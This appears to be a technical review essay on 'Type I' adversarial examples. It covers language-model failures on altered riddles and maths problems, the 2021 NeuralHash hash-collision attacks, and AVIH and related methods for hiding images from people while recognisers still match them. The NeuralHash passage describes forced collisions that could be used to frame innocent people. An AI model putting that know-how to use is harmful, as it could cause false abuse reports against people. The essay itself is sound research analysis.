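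About a fifth of the altered puzzles, such as finding an odd ball using an inaccurate balance, have no solution. Without extra instructions, o1 answered 13.8% of these correctly and DeepSeek-R1 3.1%.

### Newer models

In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They took 30 riddles and removed the trick from each. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse's name. In the altered version, he leaves on Monday, and the answer is that Monday comes three days after Friday.

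The models answered 84.9% of the real riddles correctly but only 50.7% of the altered ones. A hundred people did better on the altered riddles, with 80.5% correct compared with 50.5% on the real ones. In 90.8% of the models' errors on altered riddles, the model had looked for a trick that was no longer there. This is close to repeating the old answer, although a model can also invent a new trick. All nine models did worse on the altered riddles, and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest drop. None of them used extended reasoning, which might have helped, but it made little difference in the 2025 puzzle tests. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 25.1% on altered puzzles with extended reasoning and 26.8% without it.

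Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ReverseMath*, reversed maths problems by hiding one of the numbers, stating the original answer as a fact, and asking for the hidden number. In the boat problem, the return trip would be given as 12 hours and the model would have to find the speed of the current. Across 20 open-weight models, accuracy fell in some cases and rose in others. On problems from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 fell from 56.8% to 37.5%, but on the 2025 AIME the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 rose from 14.3% to 46.4%. An alteration can evidently make a problem easier as well as harder, which is another reason to be careful when interpreting changes in accuracy. Zhao and colleagues also found that models sometimes gave the original answer to the reversed problem, and suggest memorisation as the cause. But the reversed problem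 contains the original answer, so a model could have copied it from the question.

*MemoReason* (2026) separates questions whose right answer changes from those whose answer stays the same, which most of these benchmarks don't do. It replaces the people, places and other entities in a document with fictitious ones and then asks reasoning questions. All nine models became significantly less accurate when the right answer changed, but only three did when it stayed the same. This result would be expected if models keep giving the old answers, but accuracy could also have fallen because knowledge of the real entities helped with the original document and not with the fictitious one.

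### Memory or an ignored condition

A model might answer "12 hours" because it has memorized the boat problem, or because it gives the word "drifting" too little weight in any problem. Only the second explanation matches the missing features of image classifiers.

*Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) describes a way to detect memorisation by combining small edits that change a problem's meaning with paraphrases that preserve it. A model that recalls a stored solution should keep its old answer when the meaning changes, and may fail when a paraphrase hides the familiar wording. A model that ignores a condition should also keep its old answer when the meaning changes, but it should still solve the paraphrased problem because it doesn't rely on the familiar wording. Paraphrases are therefore better than meaning changes for telling the two explanations apart.

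Results of this kind point to memory for famous problems. In *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026), models solved classic probability puzzles almost perfectly, but their accuracy fell by more than 20% on average when the puzzles had the same structure in a different guise. (One altered puzzle belongs to the other kind. It is a version of the Monty Hall problem, about whether to switch doors in a game show, in which the right answer is to stay and not, as usual, to switch.)

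Fascendini and colleagues have more direct evidence. They gave each model the first 40% of a riddle and asked it to continue word for word. The models reproduced up to 43% of the riddles almost exactly. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. If the models were merely bad at noticing conditions, it's hard to see why they would do worse on altered versions of riddles they knew better.

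The evidence that memory causes the errors is weaker for competition mathematics. MATH has a training half, which developers often use to train models, and a test half. If memory caused the errors, accuracy should fall more between the original and hard versions of problems from the training half. It did for GPT-4o (31 points against 23), but it fell slightly less for o1-mini (15 against 17) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (24 against 28). This doesn't rule out memory, because the test half has also been public for years. Only one response in the study repeated the response to the original problem word for word. Hardly any of these errors would count as memorisation under the strict definition in *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026), which requires reproducing earlier text almost exactly.

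A model that has memorised a problem also does not necessarily repeat its answer when the problem is changed. MetaMath-13B, a small mathematics model, solved 32.3% of the original problems from the training half but only 7.3% of their simple versions, which looks like clear memorisation. But only 13 of its 258 errors on the simple versions matched the original problem's answer.

Models can also make errors when they have no stored solution to the specific question. *BrainBench* (2026) includes questions about getting to a nearby car wash or repair shop, and the model recommends walking even though the car has to get there too. According to the paper, walking is the right answer to most questions about short trips, and this pattern overrides the one condition that matters.

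Memory and ignored conditions probably both contribute to the errors. In the experiment by Puli and colleagues, the model gave some weight to a perfect clue, but a large shortcut outweighed it. Familiar wording could be the shortcut here. The models can use the changed condition, since Claude solved the presenters' problem in half its attempts and a plain instruction helped o1 with the puzzles. A cleaner test would use pairs of unpublished problems. If models still missed the altered condition, memory of a particular problem couldn't be the reason.

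### Whether a benchmark is an attack

No one searched for wording that would fool o1 on the boat problem. Chen and colleagues note that, broadly, an adversarial example is any input "crafted intentionally to confuse a model", and the altered puzzles fit this description because the annotators tried to keep them looking like the originals. The formal definition of Type I doesn't require a search either, and Tramèr and colleagues made their altered digits without using any model. So it seems reasonable to call an altered question a Type I example if the model solved the original and then repeated that answer, and to call the benchmark a test for such examples rather than an attack.

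A benchmark measures how often a fixed set of edits causes errors, while an attacker needs only one edit that works and can try thousands. Song and colleagues had the models' weights and succeeded nearly every time, but those models were much smaller and had a narrower task. The low rates of repeated answers in *MATH-Perturb* therefore don't show how well a deliberate search would do against the same models, especially since an attacker could also resubmit a question until the model made a mistake.

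## Surveys and case reports: what these inputs are used for

Type I inputs work even if people notice the change, as long as the model's answer stays the same. This makes them useful to impostors and saboteurs, but also to people with no hostile intent, such as the owner of a private photograph.

| Purpose | Who benefits | What stays hidden, and from whom | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being accepted as someone else | An impostor | The change of person, from the recogniser | Laboratory tests on face recognisers |
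| Setting off a false alarm | Someone who wants to overload a system or frame its users | The harmless content, from the detector | Demonstrated on one part of a planned system |
| Hiding an image from people | The person in the picture | The content, from anyone who sees the file | Laboratory tests |
| Limiting an image to one authorised model | The image's owner | The content, from people and other models | Proposed, with some supporting measurements |
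| Finding what a model ignores | Researchers and developers | Nothing | Demonstrated |

### Who would want a Type I input

Nie and colleagues suggest that their noise images could pass for an authorised user in a face recognition system, but they tested only object classifiers. The noise would probably have to reach the recogniser as a file, because holding a printed sheet of static in front of a camera would attract attention, and printing and photographing it would disturb the pixel values it depends on. Tang and colleagues got FaceNet to match faces of different apparent gender, but their new faces were synthetic, and an impostor needs his own face to pass for someone else's. Ahmadieh and Karimian's *DiffAttack* comes closer to impersonation, since it alters one person's photograph until a recogniser matches it to another person.

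These were all laboratory experiments, so they don't show whether anyone has used a Type I input against a deployed face or object recogniser. Such an attack could easily go unnoticed, because the system would log a successful impersonation as an ordinary match.

For object detection, Nie and colleagues compare a Type II attack to a missed detection and a Type I attack to a false alarm. An attacker might want a false alarm to waste the operator's time or bring suspicion on somebody. They didn't test this either. The best-documented similar case is the set of collisions that outsiders found in Apple's NeuralHash in 2021.

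Su and colleagues' work on stored photographs aimed to hide images for their owners' benefit. Nie and colleagues propose a form of encryption in which one specified network can extract hidden information from what looks like noise. Their measurements give this some support, since the noisiest images usually kept their label on the intended network but rarely on others. But the network extracts only a label, and with 1,000 ImageNet classes a label conveys at most $\log_2 1000$, or about 10 bits. The only secret key is the choice of network, so anyone who tried the well-known public networks might find the right one.

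Researchers can use these inputs to find out what a model ignores, which requires no deception. Feather and colleagues did this with metamers, and Tang and colleagues used Type I faces to retrain FaceNet.

### The NeuralHash collisions

In 2021, Apple planned to check photos that people upload to iCloud for known images of child sexual abuse. The first stage, NeuralHash, would run on the user's device. It turns each photo into a fingerprint, or hash, which the device would compare with an encrypted list of hashes from child-safety organisations.

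Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing*, describe how it works. A neural network $M$ reduces the photo, resized to 360 by 360 pixels, to 128 numbers. A fixed matrix $B$ turns these into 96 numbers, and each of those becomes a 1 if it is positive and a 0 if it is negative:

$$H(x) = \mathrm{step}\left(B\,M(x)\right)$$

Unlike a cryptographic hash, which changes completely when a file changes slightly, a perceptual hash such as NeuralHash should stay the same when someone resizes, crops or compresses a photo. NeuralHash reduces a resized photo of 388,800 numbers to 96 bits, so a vast number of images must share each hash, and such a collision is a fault only if the images look unrelated.

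MacRumors' *Apple Says NeuralHash Tech Impacted by 'Hash Collisions' Is Not the Version* (2021) reports that on 18 August 2021 the developer Asuhariet Yvgar said he had extracted NeuralHash from iOS 14.3, where Apple had hidden the code, and rebuilt it. Another user then produced two non-matching images with the same hash. Apple replied that this was a generic version of the algorithm, not the final one. Matthew Green, a Johns Hopkins University cryptographer and critic of the scheme, expected the final version to have collisions too, though he allowed that Apple might change the function first. Apple also told reporters that it had built the system with collisions in mind, according to press coverage quoted in *NeuralHash Implementation and Collision* (2021).

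A security document from Apple (2021) describes the other safeguards. In a test on 100 million ordinary photographs, NeuralHash wrongly matched three to the list. Apple assumed a worse rate, one in a million, and expected to set a threshold of 30 matches, below which its servers could not decrypt any of them. It calculated that the chance of wrongly flagging an account would then be below one in a trillion. (Apple calls the assumed rate two orders of magnitude more cautious than the measured one, but the difference is a factor of about 33.)

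This calculation covers only accidental matches. At one false match per million photos, a library of a million photos would contain one on average, and 30 by chance would be almost impossible. But someone who can make one false match on purpose can make 30. The sphere classifiers had the same problem.

Apple relied on two further checks against deliberate collisions. A second hash, whose details it kept private, would compare a reduced copy of each matching image with the list again. Human reviewers would then look at any image that matched both times. Human review is a strong check because a Type I input, by definition, looks different from the target to a person. Nicholas Weaver, another researcher quoted by MacRumors, thought that forged matches could do little more than annoy Apple's reviewers until the company filtered them out.

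An attacker would also need hashes from the list, more than 30 colliding images and a way to get them onto the victim's phone. The list's secrecy is only a partial obstacle because, as the blog Educated Guesswork points out, an attacker who knows an image on the list and has the algorithm can compute its hash.

The computer-vision company Roboflow tested the idea of a second check by running colliding images through CLIP, a network that matches pictures with words. CLIP linked the real photograph to words about dogs and the synthetic one to words such as "generated". Nobody had designed the images to fool CLIP, so the result is weak evidence of how well the check would work against a determined attacker, but it fits Feather and colleagues' finding that much of what one network ignores is specific to that network.

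Struppek and colleagues then measured how often someone could force a collision. They used the hashes of 20,580 dog photographs in place of the secret list, and tried to give each of 10,000 ImageNet photographs one of these hashes while changing its appearance as little as possible. They succeeded with 90.81% of the photographs. The altered photographs had an average similarity of 0.965 to their originals, where 1 means identical, although some had conspicuous patches of colour.

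As with *DiffAttack*, each altered photograph is a Type II example relative to its own original and a Type I example relative to the unrelated picture whose hash it now shares. In one case, a photograph of a protest march received the hash of a completely different image. The 90.81% is probably not the exact rate for pairs that differ this much, because ImageNet contains many breeds of dog and some of the matched pairs may both have shown dogs. The target was also whichever listed hash was already closest to the photograph's own, and matching one particular image could be harder.

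NeuralHash was too sensitive as well, since nearly invisible changes altered the hashes of all 10,000 photographs. The hashes also revealed a little about the pictures. A classifier given only the hash picked the right one of 1,000 ImageNet classes 4.34% of the time, compared with 0.1% for random guessing.

Struppek and colleagues warn that attackers could use collisions to frame innocent people. Their experiments cover only the hash on the device, so they don't show that a forged match would get past the second hash and the reviewers. They also describe a scenario in which a government controls the system and spreads altered political images to identify the people who save them. Those later checks would be less reassuring in that case. To protect against government pressure, Apple planned to accept only hashes that organisations in at least two jurisdictions had supplied independently, and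 promised to refuse requests to report anything else.

The 2021 collisions were produced for one component of Apple's scheme, before the scheme was in operation. They prove that images that look unrelated can share a hash in software Apple had already shipped, but not that anyone used such collisions to get an innocent person reported.

### Images that people can read and machines can't

Type II attacks can also protect an image's owner by making an unwanted system give the wrong answer for a picture that looks normal to people. Sun, Jin and Lin (2022) apply this to face photographs on social media in *Minimum Noticeable Difference based Adversarial Privacy Preserving Image Generation*. They look for the least visible change that misleads recognition, and they checked image quality with human viewers and automatic measures.

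*Exploiting vulnerabilities of deep neural networks for privacy protection* (Sanchez-Matilla, Li and colleagues, 2020) presents a method to stop classifiers from recognising sensitive places such as hospitals and places of worship. A photograph's owner usually doesn't know which classifier will process it, so at each step the method randomly picks a classifier and a defence, such as JPEG compression, to avoid fitting the noise to only one of them. The classifiers tested were right about only 48% to 58% of the unaltered pictures. Simply changing a classifier's answer is therefore risky, because if the first answer was wrong, the new one might be the true label.

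Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks for Good*, survey this kind of protection and give a common template for it:

$$d(x, \tilde{x}) \leq \epsilon, \qquad F(g(\tilde{x})) \neq y$$

The owner releases $\tilde{x}$, which must stay close to the original image $x$. The unwanted system is $F$, and $y$ is the output it should normally produce. The transformation $g$ is anything that happens to the image after release and before it reaches $F$, from routine compression to a deliberate attempt to remove the protection.

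The survey covers five families of methods:

- **Privacy filters** mislead recognition. Fawkes, for example, moves a face's embedding towards a decoy identity.
- **Unlearnable examples** spoil images as training data, often by adding an easy false clue that a network learns in place of the content. One version needs only a single pixel, much like the clue that Jacobsen and colleagues planted in their digits.
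- **Generative safeguards** make image editors and similar tools fail. PhotoGuard, an early one, protects a photograph against a known editor.
- **Adversarial CAPTCHAs** are tests that people should pass and automated programs should fail.
- **Provenance marks** help to prove where an image or model came from. They are the exception to the template, because a designated verifier has to succeed in finding the mark.

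Type I attacks don't fit this template, because a hidden photograph must look different to people but still work for the authorised machine. The survey has no section on such methods. It lists *Diff-Privacy*, but as a reversible way to suppress identity, not as a way to preserve a recogniser's match.

Zhang and colleagues compare the families on three axes. Transferability is how much access to the unwanted system a method needs. Adaptability is whether the protection has survived routine processing or informed attempts to remove it. Deployment readiness describes whether a method has been tested in the laboratory, tested on outside systems or human users, or kept in sustained use. They find that researchers have tested most protections only against opponents who adapt little or not at all, and that there is little evidence from outside controlled benchmarks. Of the 34 generative safeguards,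 three have outside evidence beyond studies with people, and none has evidence of sustained use.

The families are less comparable along these axes than the survey claims. For face filters, the deployment column mostly records where the filter would run, such as on the user's device before upload, and not how thoroughly anyone has tested it. The survey's observation about timing is more useful for Type I methods. The owner must choose a protection before releasing the image, while an opponent can study the released image and keep trying. The same applies to a photograph that someone has hidden from people.

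A face filter needs noise that transfers between networks, because it must mislead recognisers that the owner has never seen. The owner of a hidden photograph, however, knows which service model has to recognise it and would prefer that no other model could. The poor transfer that Nie and colleagues measured would then be an advantage. But it would also tie the image to one network's weights, so an update to the service model could make every stored image unusable.

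## Privacy trials: images that a machine recognises and a person cannot

A company that uses face recognition at its gates might keep its reference photographs, called the gallery, on a rented cloud server. When a camera photographs someone at a gate, the service model turns the picture into an embedding and finds the closest match in the gallery. Anyone who breaks into the server can see every face. Ordinary encryption would prevent this, but the service model can't recognise faces in encrypted photographs. Su and colleagues designed Adversarial Visual Information Hiding (AVIH) for this situation. It replaces each photograph with a protected image that looks like noise to people but still works in the unchanged service model, and the owner can turn it back into a photograph.

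### Other ways to hide an image

Homomorphic encryption lets a server calculate with encrypted numbers and return an encrypted answer, without revealing the image or the result to the server. It supports only addition and multiplication, while neural networks also use steps such as setting negative numbers to zero. Developers must therefore approximate those steps or use a simpler network, which often reduces accuracy. *Recoverable Privacy-Preserving Image Classification through Noise-like Adversarial Examples* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) reports that the homomorphic method TAPAS classified 7.8% of ImageNet images correctly, compared with 77.8% for an ordinary network on unencrypted images.

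A related approach, multi-party computation, splits the calculation between the user and the server, which must exchange messages throughout. One such system, MiniONN, needed more than nine minutes and 9,000 megabytes of messages to classify a 32-by-32-pixel image.

Perceptual encryption scrambles a picture's appearance using a secret rule. The service model usually has to be retrained on scrambled pictures, after which it may no longer work on normal ones. Steganography hides a private picture inside an innocent-looking one. The owner can extract the private picture later, but the service model may recognise only the cover picture.

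| Method | Speed of recognition | Service model | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homomorphic encryption | Very slow for large networks | Modified | Often much lower |
| Perceptual encryption | Normal | Usually retrained | Somewhat lower on protected images, often poor on originals |
| Steganography | Normal | Unchanged | No guarantee for the hidden picture |
| AVIH | Normal, after a slow search to protect each image | Unchanged | Almost the same |

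In *Exploiting Type I Adversarial Examples to Hide Data Information*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested a method that uses a trained generator to turn digits into noise. It allowed more than 20 million predictions an hour on MNIST, compared with just over 50,000 for CryptoNets, which uses homomorphic encryption, and 738 for SecureML, which uses multi-party computation. However, the systems don't offer the same protection, because the generator method still lets the server see the predicted label, which Gao and colleagues acknowledge reduces privacy.

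### How AVIH makes a protected image

AVIH uses two networks whose weights stay fixed during the search. One is the service model $f_s$. The other is the key model $G$, a private network that the owner first trains to copy its input. The search then adjusts the pixels of $x'$, the protected version of photograph $x$, to minimise

$$L(x') = \|f_s(x) - f_s(x')\|_2^2 + \lambda L_v(x') + \mu \|x - G(x')\|_2^2$$

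The first term keeps the service model's embedding of the protected image close to that of the photograph. The last term makes the key model turn the protected image back into the photograph. The key model has learned to copy normal pictures, but the search finds noise that that model converts into a particular face. Sun and colleagues exploited a similar weakness earlier by making an autoencoder reconstruct a clean "1" from noise.

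The middle term, the variance-consistency loss, removes visible outlines. It divides each colour channel into overlapping blocks of 4 by 4 pixels and adds up the pixel values in each block. With $S_{c,n}$ for the total in block $n$ of channel $c$, the loss is

$$L_v(x') = \sum_{c \in \{R,G,B\}} \mathrm{Var}(S_{c,1}, \dots, S_{c,N})$$

On a scale from 0 to 1, a 16-pixel block of dark hair with values of 0.1 adds up to 1.6, while a block of pale forehead with values of 0.8 adds up to 12.8. The loss penalises this difference. It does not distinguish a block of uniform mid-grey from a tiny chessboard of black and white pixels, because both add up to 8. The loss therefore suppresses the large light and dark areas that make a face visible, but still allows fine detail, which can carry the information the two networks need.

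The search usually starts from random pixels. At each step, it computes the gradient of the whole loss and updates a running total $g$, then moves the image against it:

$$g_{k+1} = \alpha g_k + \frac{\nabla L(x'_k)}{\|\nabla L(x'_k)\|_2^2}, \qquad x'_{k+1} = x'_k - \beta g_{k+1}$$

Whenever the loss has risen more than a set number of times, the algorithm reduces the step size $\beta$ by 15% and restarts the count. The reduction is probably important because the formula divides by the square of the gradient's length. Halving the gradient therefore doubles its contribution to the step, so without the reduction the steps would tend to get longer as the search approached a solution.

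More steps make the embeddings more similar but take longer. With 100 steps, the embeddings had an average cosine similarity of 0.973 (1 means they point in the same direction), and a batch took 5.7 seconds on an NVIDIA TITAN Xp. With 600 steps, the similarity rose to 0.997 and the time to 32.7 seconds. If a batch held one image, protecting a gallery of 12,878 photographs with 600 steps each would take almost five days, although Su and colleagues found that larger batches reduced the time per image considerably.

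### Why pixel distance left the outlines visible

An earlier form of the loss rewarded distance from the original instead of penalising variance:

$$\|f_s(x) - f_s(x')\|_2^2 - \lambda \|x - x'\|_2^2$$

The protected images had very different colours from the originals, but clear outlines of the faces remained. This is because the distance term pushes the search towards a black-and-white negative of the photograph, and people can often make out a face in a negative. A pixel with an original value of 0.8 moves furthest by going to 0, and one with a value of 0.1 by going to 1, so the negative is the image at the greatest possible distance from the photograph. The other terms stop the search from going that far.

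Su and colleagues could remove the outlines without the variance-consistency loss, but only by making the recovered photograph much worse. They also tried two alternatives, pushing the protected image towards plain grey and penalising differences between neighbouring pixels, but preferred the variance-consistency loss to both.

The same comparison shows that a low score on their main measure of hiding, the structural similarity index (SSIM), is weak evidence that people can't recognise the image. SSIM compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of small areas in two images, and equals 1 if they are identical. The images made with the distance loss scored lower than those made with the variance-consistency loss, although only the distance-loss images showed outlines. SSIM can even fall below zero when one pattern reverses the other, as in a photographic negative, whereas unrelated noise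 scores close to zero.

### The trial on face photographs

Su and colleagues tested AVIH on the 13,233 face photographs in LFW. They chose 12 people who each had more than 12 photographs, for a total of 355, and put the other 12,878 photographs in the gallery. They then added one photograph of one of the 12 people to the gallery and checked whether the recogniser matched that person's remaining photographs to it. They repeated this with the other photographs and averaged the results.

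In one version of the trial, they protected only the added photograph. In the other, they protected the whole gallery. They used four recognisers:

| Recogniser | Accuracy, originals | One photograph protected | Whole gallery protected | Similarity of embeddings | SSIM, protected image | SSIM, recovered image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaFace | 98.6% | 98.6% | 98.6% | 0.997 | 0.028 | 0.893 |
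| ArcFace | 96.5% | 96.5% | 96.5% | 0.994 | 0.030 | 0.903 |
| CosFace | 89.4% | 89.2% | 89.3% | 0.998 | 0.028 | 0.899 |
| SphereFace | 80.3% | 80.0% | 80.6% | 0.996 | 0.029 | 0.906 |

Protection never changed the accuracy by more than 0.3 percentage points. Embeddings this similar should give nearly the same accuracy, since a similarity of 0.994 corresponds to an angle of only about 6 degrees. The trial covered just 12 people, but the similarity scores make a big loss of accuracy unlikely in a larger trial.

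A separate team, Jang, Lyu and colleagues (2024), confirmed the main result in *Unveiling Hidden Visual Information*, a paper mainly about recovering the hidden faces. They applied AVIH to galleries of 2,000 images and report the same recognition rate on LFW, 98.40%, with either the original or the protected gallery. Their version kept a small weight on the distance loss, so it wasn't an exact repeat.

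The key model doesn't have to be trained on faces. When Su and colleagues trained it on COCO, a collection of photographs of everyday objects, the accuracy with one protected photograph was at most 0.4 points below the original, and the recovered faces were about as good. Recovery also still worked after some damage to the file. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 10 grey levels out of 255 lowered the recovered image's SSIM from 0.93 to 0.81. This test didn't measure how well the service model recognises a protected image after such damage.

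The evidence that people can't identify the faces consists of sample pictures and automatic measures. The samples look like noise, but a convincing test would be to ask people to match protected images to photographs, as Feather and colleagues asked participants to identify metamers.

The trial also protected only the gallery. The photographs to be identified were unaltered, like pictures from the camera at the gate, so the server would still receive a recognisable photograph of everyone who was checked.

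### Classification, where the sender already knows the answer

Su and colleagues also applied AVIH to object classification, and compared it with two earlier methods on CIFAR-10. LIE is a form of perceptual encryption and retrains the classifier on scrambled images. ITP trains a network to transform images so that an existing classifier still recognises them, but the owner can't recover the originals. These are the results for ResNet50:

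| Method | Accuracy, originals | Accuracy, protected images | SSIM, protected image | SSIM, recovered image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIE | 11.0% | 91.5% | 0.178 | 1.000 |
| ITP | 95.5% | 90.2% | 0.073 | Not recoverable |
| AVIH | 95.53% | 95.28% | 0.198 | 0.923 |

AVIH preserved accuracy best, including for VGG19, another standard classifier, which scored 93.95% on both the original and the protected images. ResNet50 scored 86% on ImageNet images before and after protection, but this test included only 50 images.

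AVIH did worse at hiding the images. Its CIFAR-10 images were slightly more similar to the originals than LIE's and much more similar than ITP's, by the measure that Su and colleagues rely on for faces. They still describe LIE's protection as weaker than AVIH's, presumably because of how the pictures look. AVIH's images may have scored as more similar partly because the CIFAR-10 searches began from the original image instead of random pixels.

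A more basic objection to using AVIH for classification is that the server returns a label the owner already has. To protect an image, the owner must first run the classifier on the original to find out which label to preserve. Attaching that label to a conventionally encrypted file would be simpler and would reveal no more about the content.

The objection applies to the method of Liu and colleagues too. They generate random noise from a secret key and adjust it until the classifier gives it the photograph's label. An encoder network then combines the photograph and the noise into an encoded image $u$, which they blend with more of the same noise:

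$$x' = (1 - \lambda)u + \lambda n_{\text{adv}}$$

With $\lambda$ at 0.8, the noise $n_{\text{adv}}$ directly supplies four-fifths of each pixel's value, and it already has the correct label. Unsurprisingly, accuracy was the same before and after protection, at 77.80% on ImageNet and 97.09% on CIFAR-10.

The quality of the recovered images is the more impressive result. An authorised user recreates the noise from the secret key, subtracts it and decodes what remains. On VGGFace2, a collection of face photographs, the recovered images had a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 48 decibels, or an average error of about one grey level out of 255. Their SSIM was 0.997, compared with about 0.9 for AVIH on LFW, although the two tests used different photographs. Liu and colleagues also used the adversarial noise as the cover image for four existing steganography methods. This worked, but with a visible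 loss of quality, as the best method reached 34 decibels.

They suggest, for example, that a government department could store photographs of driving licences this way and still sort them by class. A stored label would serve this purpose if the department wanted only the classes it had computed in advance. If it later wanted to use a different classifier, the protected images probably wouldn't help either, because their noise was made for the old one.

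Gao and colleagues avoid part of the problem by training a generator once. The user can then turn new images into noise without running the classifier on each one. But on MNIST, one classifier was slightly more accurate on some of the protected images than on the originals. This suggests that the generator had learned to recognise digits itself, so some of the work meant for the cloud had moved to the user's computer. Gao and colleagues also note that non-experts may find it hard to run the generator.

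Their second method hides an image in a natural-looking picture of another class. One generator turns the image into a picture of the new class, but the classifier doesn't give this picture the original label, so a second generator adds noise to restore it. For CIFAR-10 and ten ImageNet classes, they recommend allowing changes of up to 0.14 per pixel, or about 36 grey levels. Even then, accuracy was somewhat lower than with pure noise. The second stage is a Type II attack on the new picture, so the classifier's mistake comes from its sensitivity to noise. The same may be true of He and colleagues' images.

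### What AVIH does not hide

A protected image hides a person's appearance but not their identity. Its embedding is almost identical to the original's, so anyone with the gallery and the service model can use a photograph from social media to check whether the person in it is in the gallery. They can also tell which protected images show the same person.

The server could get the same matches from a plain list of embeddings, with the photographs stored separately under ordinary encryption. The owner could then recover every photograph exactly, and no slow search would be needed. This would reveal identities just as AVIH does. AVIH's practical advantage is that it works with a service that accepts only image files, but Su and colleagues don't compare the two approaches.

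AVIH also needs the service model's weights to compute its gradients. Su and colleagues consider this feasible for most image storage, but acknowledge that it limits the method elsewhere. A customer of a commercial recognition service usually can't download the model, so the provider would have to make the protected images and would see the originals while doing so.

Protected images also stop working when the service changes its model. In four tests by Su and colleagues on a recogniser other than the one used for protection, accuracy was 0% each time. An upgrade within the same model family may be enough to cause this. Jang and colleagues made protected images for a small recogniser and tested them on a larger version of AdaFace. On two of three face collections, they did no better than random faces. On the third, LFW, they scored 14.9%, compared with 3.6% for random faces and 99.8% for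 the originals.

Su and colleagues present this as a security benefit, but the owner has to protect the whole gallery again whenever the model changes. An owner who has kept only protected images must first use the key model to recover the photographs, which loses some quality, and the loss could build up over several updates. Keeping the originals elsewhere would avoid this, but the owner would then have little need for the key model.

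### Later methods for faces and pedestrians

Newer face methods try to remove some of these limits. *Privacy-Preserving Face Recognition Using Trainable Feature Subtraction* (Mi, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) subtracts a network's reconstruction of a photograph from the original and uses the difference for recognition. The difference contains little that a person can see, and random shuffling removes more of the detail. The recogniser is trained together with this process, so the method loses AVIH's main convenience of working with an existing model.

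*PixelFade* (2024) deals with pedestrian re-identification, which matches people across different cameras. It gradually replaces a picture's pixels until the result resembles random noise. According to the paper, earlier methods left contours or the colour of people's clothes visible. Noise was also a more secure target than a picture of someone else. Attempted recoveries had an SSIM of 0.18 with the original when the target was noise, compared with 0.53 when it was another person's picture.

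Anyone who sees a noise image can tell that it has been altered. *SIDeR* (Bao, Du and colleagues, 2026) instead produces a natural-looking face that appears to belong to a different person. Its definition requires that people see a different face, that a recogniser's similarity score stay above its matching threshold, and that the correct password restore the original. The first condition relies on human judgement, whereas AVIH uses a distance condition, so *SIDeR*'s definition is closer to Tang and colleagues' version of a Type I attack.

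*SIDeR* uses Stable Diffusion to change the face's appearance while keeping its match, then uses a reversible network to hide the original photograph inside the new picture, combining a Type I attack with steganography. Bao and colleagues report a success rate of up to 99% on black-box recognisers. If success means a match with the original person, as their definition implies, these images, unlike AVIH's, don't depend on one model's weights. They would be more likely to keep matching after a change of recogniser, but more recognisers could also identify the person.

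They also report that recovery was 41.28% better than with earlier methods, measured by peak signal-to-noise ratio. This ratio is in decibels, which are logarithmic, so the percentage is hard to interpret without the starting value. An increase from 30 to about 42 decibels, for instance, would reduce the mean squared error by a factor of 17.

### Medical images and vision-language models

Research on medical images has similar aims, but much of it does not use Type I attacks. *Secure-by-Disguise* (2026) evaluates methods that transform medical images with a secret key before a cloud provider trains a model on them. It assumes that the provider does its job correctly but may try to learn about the patients. These methods are closer to perceptual encryption than to Type I attacks, because the model learns from the disguised images.

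*Keyed Nonlinear Transform* (2026) keeps the image at the hospital and sends only transformed features to the server. Its main privacy test is whether the server can compare features and tell which ones belong to the same patient. A face gallery has to preserve this kind of match, so AVIH would fail the test by design, and a method that passes it would be useless for AVIH's purpose.

*ROFI* (2025) changes a patient's face to remove their identity but keeps the visible signs of eye disease. If the label is the diagnosis, it should stay the same for both the doctor and the machine, so this is desired stability rather than a Type I attack. A private key can restore the original face. The reported protection rate was still 96.96% after the researchers tried to construct a universal key.

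For vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, the closest methods also remove private details without making the whole picture unreadable. *When Visual Privacy Protection Meets Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) trains an anonymiser to do this while a black-box model continues to perform its task. In *Seeing Without Exposing*, Xu and Liu (2026) replace sensitive elements with equivalent ones and keep the surrounding context. They report average gains across four model families of 10.4% on private-text categories and 8.5% in evaluations by multimodal models. In *VIP*, Brachemi Meftah, Hamidouche and colleagues (2025) take a Type II approach, the reverse of AVIH, and hide chosen parts of an image from the model.

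Applying AVIH to a vision-language model would create a new privacy problem, because such a model can describe images, whereas a face recogniser returns only an embedding. If a protected image preserved all of the model's answers, anyone with access to the model could use it to get a description of the hidden picture.

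## Attempts to recover the hidden images

Someone who breaks into a server with an AVIH gallery finds thousands of images that look like noise. How much the intruder can learn from them depends on what else he has:

| What the attacker has besides the protected images | What this makes possible |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Little, in the tests so far |
| The service model | Computing every embedding, which points to a person's identity and probably to a likeness |
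| The service model and ordinary photographs of other people | Training a substitute for the key model, if enough images share a key |
| Some of the originals, paired with their protected versions | Training a network to undo the protection of every image with the same key |

An outside thief might get only the files. The cloud provider runs the service model, so it has both, and anyone can download some widely used recognisers.

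### The designers' own tests

Su and colleagues trained 16 key models with the same data and settings, changing only the random starting weights. They protected images with one key model at a time and tried to recover them with the others, but failed. They conclude that an attacker who knows the key model's structure and training settings still can't recover the images without knowing the starting weights.

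They also argue that the key is too large to guess, since the key model has about 11.4 million weights. This rules out trying every key, but attackers rarely need to. A cipher that swaps each letter of the alphabet for another has about $4 \times 10^{26}$ possible keys, yet people can solve it by hand by counting how often each letter appears. Similarly, an attacker can use gradients to work towards a network that does the key model's job.

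Their statistical tests have a similar weakness. Neighbouring pixels are much less correlated in the protected images than in photographs, and the pixel values roughly follow a bell curve. But the service model still extracts a face's embedding from this noise, so the noise contains information about the face that the tests don't detect.

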